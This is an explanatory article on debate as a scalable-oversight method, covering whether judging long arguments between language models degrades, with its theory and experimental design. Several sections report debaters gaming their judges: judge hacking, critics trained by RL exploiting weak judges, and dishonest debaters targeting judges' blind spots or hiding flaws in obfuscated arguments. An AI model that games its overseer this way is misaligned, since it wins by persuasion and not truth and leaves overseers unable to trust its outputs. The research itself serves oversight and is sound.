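# Measuring How Reasoning Quality Decays in Long Arguments Between AI Models

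## What a long exchange between AI models is and why its length matters

In research on AI safety, *debate* is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a *judge* decides which answer is right. The models are usually large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the debaters at the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure. Language models were then too weak to debate in words, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, so the paper relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images. Many groups have since run debates between language models, but nearly all of those debates were short.

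The proposal responds to a problem with supervision. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its outputs and rewarding those rated well. When the raters can neither do nor check the model's work, their ratings become a poor measure of its quality. Researchers call the search for a solution *scalable oversight*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous AI agent whose full output even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider AI research tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days.

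Debate is meant to make the judge's job easier. Irving and colleagues start from tasks where checking is easier than doing. For example, a person who could not make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. When checking is also too hard, a second model can point to an alleged flaw in the answer, so that the judge need only examine that part. If the alleged flaw is itself hard to assess, the first model points out what is wrong with the allegation, and the exchange continues until the two disagree about something the judge can settle unaided. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score if two strong players play the game out from there.

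Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter for each setting. The assumption can fail in at least two ways, both of which have more opportunity to occur in long exchanges. A debater may win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as a liking for long answers, instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*. A debater may also produce an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate, so the honest opponent cannot show where it goes wrong.

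### A disputed sum

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, use a school math problem that shows how a debate between models works. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One of their models at one point answered 560, and the imagined debate here will open with that mistake.

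In the proposal, there are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds, so the chest holds 175 + 140 + 245 = 560 gems. According to the critique, "35 fewer" describes only the rubies, so the solution has wrongly subtracted 35 a second time and there should be 280 emeralds. The rebuttal is that emeralds are counted from rubies and rubies from diamonds, so the shortfall carries over to the emeralds. The judge can settle this without solving the problem again, by rereading one clause to check whether 35 should be subtracted from the emeralds. The judge rejects the solution because the clause includes no such subtraction.

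The judge could have done this whole sum alone. But debate is meant for cases where the solution might run to a hundred pages, and a critique that narrows the dispute to one line would save nearly all the work. A critique can also mislead. Suppose the proposer had said 595 and the critic had wrongly insisted on subtracting the second 35. A judge who voted straight after the critique might well have rejected a correct answer, and only a rebuttal could have prevented this. An extra turn gives one side another chance to persuade the judge. Whether it helps the judge depends on whether that side is right and on whether the judge checks the claim or just goes along with the last speaker.

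In one common format, the *proposer-critic debate*, one model gives a solution and another criticizes it, sometimes followed by a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) allows the critic to agree with the proposer, while *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic with a reward that rises whenever the judge votes against the proposer. In the other common format, the experimenters assign each debater one of two fixed answers to defend.

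To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the judge question the consultant, and run every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. That makes consultancy rather easy to beat, since half of the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer an open version, in which the model defends its own answer.

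### Debate and peer discussion

In *peer discussion*, models read each other's answers and revise their own, without a judge. Du and colleagues gave their gem problem to two copies of the same model, which first answered separately. One answered 225 and the other 595. After each read the other's solution, the first changed its answer to 560 and the second kept 595. After another reading, both answered 595. If the models still disagree at the end, a majority vote can decide the answer, as in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025).

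The literature usually calls this "multi-agent debate", which causes much confusion because it shares little with judged debate beyond the fact that models read each other's text. In multi-agent debate, models are told to use what their peers wrote, and they succeed when their own final answers are right. In judged debate, models try to win. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater who changes its answer halfway has lost, and the experimenter scores the verdict of a third party who took no part in the argument.

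An additional round therefore has different effects in peer discussion and in debate. In peer discussion, it gives every model another chance to change its mind, for better or worse, and the obvious danger is that a model with the right answer gives way to the others. In debate, the models may never change their positions, but the round gives the judge more evidence, more text to read and more attempts at persuasion. Results from one setting therefore may not apply to the other. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that models discussing legal questions gradually got worse over more rounds, but this doesn't show that a judge would get worse when listening to two models argue a legal case. Similarly, a finding that judges ignore rebuttals would not show that peers stop learning from each other after one exchange.

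Results from one debate format don't necessarily transfer to another, even when both use a judge, so an evaluator has to test the format that someone intends to use. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the models to work together to find the crux of their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. Judging accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for standard debate.

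### Turns, rounds and depth

A *turn* is one contribution by one model. A *round* is complete when every debater has had one turn. *Depth* is the number of rounds before the verdict or final answer, or the number of turns if a study counts turns instead. The gem debate above had three turns, two by the proposer and one by the critic, so it lasted one and a half rounds.

Within a round, debaters may write simultaneously, each seeing only what came before the round, or sequentially, so that the later speaker can answer the earlier one in the same round. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Peer discussions are mostly simultaneous. For example, in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), no model starts a new round until all have finished the current one. Published round counts need careful reading because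 the use of "round" varies. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) counts a single exchange of feedback between two models as a round. Du and colleagues label the models' separate first answers "Round 1" in an illustration, but in their description of the method, a round of debate starts only after those answers exist.

Length matters because the judge's best guess can change with every turn. Irving and colleagues imagine two models arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali is ahead again. A judge who stopped the exchange after the third turn would have wrongly chosen Alaska, quite possibly with complete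 confidence.

This example stays short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else one could say about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues expected well-trained debaters to argue this way, and they have a formal argument that more turns let a limited judge settle harder questions. Real exchanges may not stay on a single line of argument. In an update on its debate research, Anthropic (2023) described a design with one continuous transcript, where the judge weighs the entire argument instead of a single crux. The company expected this design to be less brittle. But hard questions require long transcripts under it, and the company expected that some would take an extreme amount of work to resolve and that others might be impossible to resolve.

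### What can decay

A debate between AI models can get worse in three ways. The judge's verdicts may become less accurate. The models' own answers may become less accurate, if the format lets them revise. Or the quality of the transcript may fall, with later turns repeating or contradicting earlier ones, drifting from the question, or leaving the last objection unanswered. Researchers measure the transcript least often. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) observes that most studies score the final answer or verdict, and that even studies of the arguments themselves have not measured whether later turns make new points.

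The accuracy of the solutions and the accuracy of the judge's verdicts can move in opposite directions. For example, a proposer might attempt ten maths problems and be allowed to correct its solutions after each critique. After one round, six solutions are right. The judge accepts those six and rejects three of the four wrong ones, so nine verdicts are correct. After four rounds, the proposer has repaired two of its mistakes, so eight solutions are right. But it has also defended every solution at length, and the judge accepts all ten, so only eight verdicts are correct.

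| | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong solutions that the judge rejects | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

The longer exchange raises the score for solutions and slightly lowers the score for verdicts. The small decline understates the damage, because a judge that accepts everything doesn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. If rounds three and four only repeated the same objection and reply in stronger words, the transcript also got worse, which neither score measures.

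Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained models in a proposer-critic game. The proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately weakened judge and found that adding a rebuttal kept the verdicts more reliable during training, even though the rebuttals became full of capital letters and accusations against the critic.

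### How short the published tests are

The main experiments in the studies introduced so far went no deeper than this. The last study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had both 507 people and language models act as judges.

| Study | Format | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debate, assigned answers | 3 rounds |
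| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Debate, assigned answers | 3 rounds |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, assigned answers | 3 rounds |
| Elasky and colleagues | Proposer-critic debate | A solution, then 2 rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Proposer-critic debate | 2 turns, or 3 with a rebuttal |
| Du and colleagues | Peer discussion | Mainly 2 rounds |
| *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* | Peer discussion | 5 rounds |

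Other studies use similar numbers of rounds. *ARGORA* (2026), a system that organizes arguments between models, uses one round, *Reading the Room* (2026) uses three, and *When Order Matters* (2026) uses four. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) notes that many studies report results only up to three or four rounds, though a few reach ten.

The choice is often sensible for anyone who wants the best answer per dollar on a given benchmark. Those three systems were first tested at different depths, and the number of rounds was capped where further rounds cost more without adding much accuracy. This approach provides little evidence about questions that three rounds cannot settle, since a benchmark on which accuracy levels off by the third round may contain few of them.

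The transcripts are also short in words. Khan and colleagues capped theirs at 900 words in total, partly because language models acting as judges tend to favour the longer argument. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 100 words a turn, or 600 words for a whole debate. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues want to use debate to supervise research tasks of five to fifteen days. Their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, depends on debate reliably rewarding honest answers on tasks of that size.

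Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about oversight from exchanges of this length. Carro and colleagues call debate a viable path toward human oversight but doubt its value when weaker models do the judging. Elasky and colleagues suggest dropping the rebuttals and keeping a single independent critique, since the later speeches did not change their judges' performance. They limit that advice to labelling answers with existing models and do not extend it to training. This limit is important because training could change how debaters use extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also saw no significant effect of the number of turns, but pointed out that trained debaters might learn to use further rounds to better attack their opponent's earlier claims. Debaters might equally learn to use them to wear the judge down. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment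 expects AI companies to be increasingly likely to train models with procedures like debate, and worries that on questions that are hard to verify, the models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

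## What the theory of debate predicts about deeper exchanges

Published debates are so short that an evaluator has to start from theory to predict what will happen at round ten or fifty. The theory borrows from computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. It gives one strong reason to expect longer debates to do better and several reasons to expect them to do worse. Each reason depends on conditions that an experimenter can check. Writing the expectations down before collecting any data matters because almost any curve is easy to explain afterwards.

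### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to argue for long debates. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are in some range. The judge can test whether any one number is prime but has no time to test them all, so Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until a single number remains for the judge to test.

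For example, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She says that four lie between 0 and 7 and three between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the one in 14–15, so Alice has to name it. She picks 15, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 3.

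Four rounds settled a dispute over 16 numbers. Each extra round doubles the range, so ten rounds would settle a dispute over 1,024 numbers, and twenty would settle one over about a million. The judge's work hardly grows, because the judge only has to check that Alice's halves add up and test one number at the end. But if the debate over a million numbers stopped after three rounds, the judge would still have to count 125,000 numbers.

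To generalize this, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions a debate can settle as the number of turns increases.

| Turns before the verdict | What happens | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | P |
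| 1 | Alice offers a solution and the judge checks it | NP |
| 2 | Bob may also object | Σ₂P |
| Fixed number *n* | Alice and Bob alternate | ΣₙP |
| Grows with the question | Alice and Bob alternate | PSPACE |

Each class contains the ones above it. In a two-turn debate, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no reply that would change the verdict. With more turns, she must have an answer to every reply Bob could make, and so on through the last turn. PSPACE, the last class, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

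This theorem is about which questions a debate can settle, not how accurate a particular judge will be after round five. If two turns can settle a question, ten more don't help, which may be why Elasky and colleagues saw no change when they removed the rebuttals. On their coding problems, a critic could show that a program was wrong by giving a single input on which it failed. The theorem also lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas an evaluator usually has to use the same judge for many problems.

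### Assumptions behind the proof

To play optimally, Bob must always point to a half that is wrong. This requires knowing the true count for every range that comes up, which may be far beyond any real model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that the 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. More rounds let a perfect critic settle harder questions, but they make a critic who guesses much less likely to catch an error. If Bob guesses and Alice puts her error in only one half each time, he has a one in two chance of following the error in each round. He therefore catches her 1 time in 16 in the four-round debate and about one time in a million in the twenty-round debate.

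The judge in the proof does little work, but it never makes a mistake in adding, keeping track of which claim is in dispute or testing the last number. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether people can do the judge's job. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate improves on a judge's own abilities only if the judge starts with some minimum level of ability.

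Both assumptions already matter in short debates. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of their five pairings of debater and judge, and in those three the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. They treat this as a hypothesis, since five pairings are few. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were right 57.6% of the time after three-round debates, up from 41.3% before, but they still fell far short of the judge in the proof.

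### Errors that add up

Suppose a judge has to follow an argument with *d* steps, and misjudges each step with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance of judging every step correctly is (1 − *e*)^*d*, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*d*. If *e* is 2% and the argument has ten steps, this is about 18%.

| Error rate per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
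| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |

An experimenter who stopped at three steps could easily miss an error rate of 2% per step, which would be ruinous at fifty.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but whatever the relation between them, the chance of at least one lies between *e* and *d* × *e*, here 2% and 20%. The low end describes a judge who gets every step wrong in 2% of debates, perhaps from misunderstanding the topic, and no step wrong in the rest. Longer debates don't make such a judge more likely to err, but running the same debate again doesn't help either.

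The assumption that a single misjudged step ruins the verdict is more doubtful, because a later turn may expose the mistake and some arguments still hold without one of their steps. The formula also applies only if the judge has to follow the whole argument. In the prime-counting debate, the judge does some simple sums and makes one real judgement at the end, so extra rounds add few chances for error.

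### Flaws that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument can mislead even a judge who never errs, because the honest debater cannot point to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in their experiments. For that reason, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) treats it as more than a theoretical concern.

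The example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being difficult. Alice can make her argument without knowing where the factors are either.

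Now suppose an argument has 100 steps, all necessary, and one contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Bob can only challenge a step at random, so he finds the flaw 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge examines a sound step and reasonably sides with Alice. Bob would need 69 independent debates for an even chance of finding the flaw at least once, and about 300 for a 95% chance, which is more work than checking all 100 steps.

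In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into parts, then break up one of those parts, and so on. Each round multiplies the difficulty of finding a false claim. If every claim has ten parts, there are 100 possible end points after two rounds and a million after six, and perhaps only one of them is false. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can insist that a sound argument of 100 steps must contain a mistake somewhere.

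### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by not using recursion. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. In the 100-step argument, Bob can now find the flaw by checking every step himself. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the solution, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

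The method also covers steps on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine improves students' learning. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction.

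With probabilities, however, small errors at many steps can again add up to a large error in the final answer. The proof therefore assumes that the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times the largest error at any step, where *K* is small. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of *K* instead of with the length of the argument, but it may still be enormous. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require tens of millions of samples of human judgement on the disputed step, though those constants were chosen to make the proof work and are not practical advice.

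The method also requires a complete argument that people could judge, short enough to write down. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgements themselves are wrong. Errors could then compound again in another form. Suppose the judge has fixed blind spots and always misjudges the same 2% of possible steps. If the one step the judge examines were chosen at random, the verdict would be wrong in 2% of debates, but Bob chooses the step. If he is dishonest and knows the judge well, he needs only one blind spot in Alice's sound argument, and the chance that 100 steps contain at least one is 87%, by the same formula as before. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others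 in which a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge may need to read very little of a debate, even when the transcript is very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently settle, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input.

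Their method resembles the one above. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ *s* bits for a computation of *s* operations, and three more bits for the result Alice gave for that operation and its two inputs. For a trillion operations, the judge reads about 43 bits. No method can get below about 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input.

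Debate query complexity measures how much the judge reads, and the debate itself may be far longer. Here Alice's transcript is as long as the computation, so it could grow a thousandfold while the judge reads only ten more bits. An evaluator should therefore record the length of the exchange and the amount the judge reads separately. The result does not apply to a language model judge that reads the whole transcript before giving its verdict. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list a test with actual language models as an open problem.

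### Giving odds on every step

Since many arguments are too long to write out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) return to recursion but change Bob's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In the last round, a human judges the subclaim directly.

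Bob can respond to the obfuscated 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and giving each step a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she cannot pick a step where his estimate is badly wrong, and she gains almost nothing from the flaw.

But a dishonest Bob could treat a sound 100-step proof in the same way and be only 1% wrong about each step. Honest debaters can count on winning only with *stable* arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn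 the conclusion, so *ρ* = 4. In a chain of 100 necessary steps, one error is enough to overturn it, so *ρ* = 100.

The proof also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim she raises. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number must stay small. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob has to be trained against her particular strategy. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

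*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes the effect of depth explicit. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ* in each round, and so catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d* over *d* rounds.

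With *ρ* = 4, this guarantees a chance of 1 in 64 after three rounds, 1 in 1,024 after five and about one in a million after ten. Exhaustive checking would take far more work, since three rounds with 99 subclaims each lead to 970,299 end points. The paper also includes a proof that no protocol can do fundamentally better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking it questions. Together they would need a number of questions proportional to *ρ*^*d*. Deep debates therefore take a lot of work even for stable arguments, though much less than for fragile ones.

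### An attempt to train it

These guarantees apply to debaters who play well, and real models have to learn to do so. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the verdicts of a stronger model, which also judged the final subclaims.

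Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative while its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. All the conditions for the proof therefore failed: the arguments were not stable, the probabilities were not accurate, and the prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's errors.

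Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence is thin because the models had only one to eight billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the prover learned too little to show what a competent one would do. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say that their results do not refute the theory. The experiment does show that rewarding models according to the protocol isn't enough to make them play it well, so an evaluator has to check the debaters' skill before applying any of the guarantees.

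### Predictions to write down

1. Accuracy should peak later on questions that take more rounds to narrow down, and rounds beyond that point should add nothing. Prime counting is a clean test, because a range of 2^*d* numbers takes *d* rounds.
2. If the judge has to follow every step, the share of debates with at least one misjudged step should lie between *e* and *d* × *e*, with *e* measured on single steps beforehand. A higher share would mean that the judge assesses a step less well inside a long transcript than alone.
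3. A judge who examines only the disputed step should lose less accuracy as arguments grow than one who reads everything, unless the critic has learned the judge's blind spots.
4. If an experimenter plants one flaw in each argument and the critic's success in finding it falls in proportion to the number of steps, the critic is guessing. Longer arguments should then favour the dishonest side.
5. At the same depth, arguments from many separate pieces of evidence should hold up better than chains in which every step is necessary.

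## Choosing the task, the rules and the unit of length

Whether an experiment can detect decay depends heavily on choices made before the first debate. An unsuitable task makes every extra round look useless, and unsuitable rules can make an advantage for the last speaker look like an effect of length.

### Questions that need more than one round

The evaluator needs questions with correctly labelled answers. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for code and logic and found most of them either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. Wrong labels are especially harmful in a study of depth. If a benchmark lists a wrong answer as correct and the honest debater needs four rounds to show that it is wrong, the score falls at round four even though the judge has improved. Debate transcripts exposed such errors in the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, where they revealed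 mismatches between what a problem asked for and what its tests checked.

Ambiguous questions cause similar problems. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates that their strongest judge had judged wrongly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer.

The task must also leave the judge room to improve. If the judge already answers 97% of the questions correctly alone, debate can't help much. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think this is why Wells and colleagues, whose model had largely mastered its maths problems before training, limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Kenton and colleagues avoided such a limit by using harder problems, of which the judge could solve about 67%. But questions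 can also be too hard. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive argument.

One round should not be enough to settle the question, and published studies neglect this requirement more often than any other. Much of the evidence on debate comes from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long texts, where the debaters can read the story and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Khan and colleagues found that language model judges became no more accurate on QuALITY with more rounds. Kenton and colleagues (2024) took this to suggest that a judge can answer the questions straight after the opening statements, which contain no rebuttals because the debaters write them without seeing each other's. If the opening statements are enough, the task cannot be used to measure what rebuttal adds,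 and a flat curve over ten rounds would be no evidence about tasks where rebuttal matters.

However, of the 16 human judges in Khan and colleagues' study who filled in a feedback form, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Whether a task is deep enough may depend on the judge, so a pilot should use the same judge as the main experiment.

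In the simplest pilot, the evaluator collects verdicts after the opening statements and keeps the questions that the judge gets wrong. Reusing those verdicts as the round-one results can make accuracy seem to rise even if the judge has not improved. Suppose a judge guesses on 200 questions and gets 100 wrong after round one. If the evaluator keeps those 100 and the judge guesses again after round two, about 50 verdicts will be right, and accuracy will seem to have risen from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator should run new debates on the selected questions and collect new verdicts at every depth, including round one.

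Another approach is to select questions by how much context they require. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) kept only QuALITY questions for which readers had needed more than one or two sentences of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the answer. Constructed tasks such as prime counting offer the most control but least resemble real disputes.

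### Hidden or visible evidence

In QuALITY debates, the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. This *information asymmetry* forces the judge to rely on the debate and lets experimenters use their most capable model as the judge. When everyone sees the same material, a judge can ignore the transcript and solve the problem alone.

Hidden evidence has a serious drawback for measuring depth, however, because each round also reveals more of the text. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters a turn from stories averaging 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal up to 1.8% of the story and ten rounds up to 18%. After 56 rounds, the judge could have read all of it. If accuracy rises with depth, the cause may be the arguments or the extra reading.

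An evaluator who needs to hide evidence from the judge can separate the effect of a longer debate from the effect of more evidence by fixing the total amount of quotation, for example by having both sides submit all their quotations with their opening statements. If the judge can see all the evidence, this problem doesn't arise, but the judge must be weaker than the debaters in some other way. One of Elasky and colleagues' pairings comes close to the ideal. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%.

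### Assigned or chosen positions

If the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, a judge who guesses scores 50% at every depth, which makes the curve easy to read. But one model then has to argue for something it may not believe, and models trained to be honest are bad at this. Khan and colleagues found that debaters defending the wrong answer often conceded. Even rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on a further 3% of questions.

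Concessions matter more in long debates because every turn is another chance to concede. If 3% of the remaining dishonest debaters conceded in each round, about 31% would have conceded by round twelve, and accuracy would rise for a reason unrelated to the judge's ability to follow an argument. The evaluator should count concessions by round and report the accuracy curve with and without the debates that included one.

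Letting the models choose which answer to defend is closer to how a developer would use debate. In Kenton and colleagues' (2024) open debates, one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other had to oppose it. The first debater chose the right answer on 84% of the questions without a hidden text, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% on them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and the evaluator has to report accuracy separately for the first debater's right and wrong choices. If the critic may agree with the proposer, as in Elasky and colleagues' format, some questions produce no dispute, and the longer debates cover only the questions on which the models disagree.

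Assigned positions are better for a first measurement of depth. A second run with chosen positions can then show whether the curve has the same shape in the format intended for use.

### Turn order and the last word

When debaters write simultaneously, neither can answer the other's final speech, so neither has the last word. When they alternate, only the last speech goes unanswered. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats, but they compared debates of a fixed length. If an evaluator cuts an alternating debate after two, three, four and five turns, the last speaker is the critic, the proposer, the critic and the proposer, respectively. A judge who favours the last speaker will make the results rise and fall from one length to the next for reasons unrelated to depth. Comparing turn two with turn four, and turn three with turn five, keeps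 the last speaker the same.

This affects how to read one of the few favourable results for longer debates. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that adding a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened, but the rebuttal both lengthened the debate and gave the proposer the last word. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge when it spoke last, so the change of last speaker might explain some of the benefit. A four-turn version ending with a second critique would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of who speaks last.

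The order of the two answers matters too. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the answers without changing the arguments sometimes changed a judge's verdict, so they had every transcript judged in both orders. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that random order was enough for estimating average accuracy. Judging both orders requires twice as many judgments, but it also shows what share of verdicts flip, which is worth tracking as the transcript grows.

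In peer discussion, the equivalent is the order in which a model reads the others' answers. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) listed the models with correct answers last, and accuracy rose by up to 22%. This shows a bias towards later answers, but it is not a usable method because it requires knowing which answers are correct. Fixed and random orders gave similar accuracy on average. But a fixed order gives the same model the favoured last place in every round of a long discussion, so shuffling before each round is safer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) lists peers from most to least confident. If later answers count for more there too, the least confident model has the most influence.

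### Word limits

Some length limit is necessary because judges favor long arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2026) first trained without one, and the critic's speeches grew until it won on almost every problem. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. At 150 words, its critiques became more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated.

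An evaluator studying length also has to decide whether to limit each turn or the whole debate. At 150 words a turn, a debate between two models has 900 words after three rounds and 3,600 after twelve, so the effect of more rounds is mixed with the effect of more text. If the total stays at 900 words, the turns in a twelve-round debate shrink to about 37 words, which is hardly enough to state an objection and support it, and the effect of more rounds is mixed with the effect of shorter turns. A limit per turn is more natural, and a few debates with three rounds of 600-word turns would show how much of any decline comes from the amount of text alone.

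The limit should also be the same in every round. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) divides 960 tokens among seven contributions: 192 for each opening, 128 for each rebuttal, 64 for each closing and 192 for the moderator's verdict. This split is reasonable for comparing debate with other methods at a fixed budget. But if an evaluator cut such a debate at each round, the last round might look weak only because its speeches are shorter.

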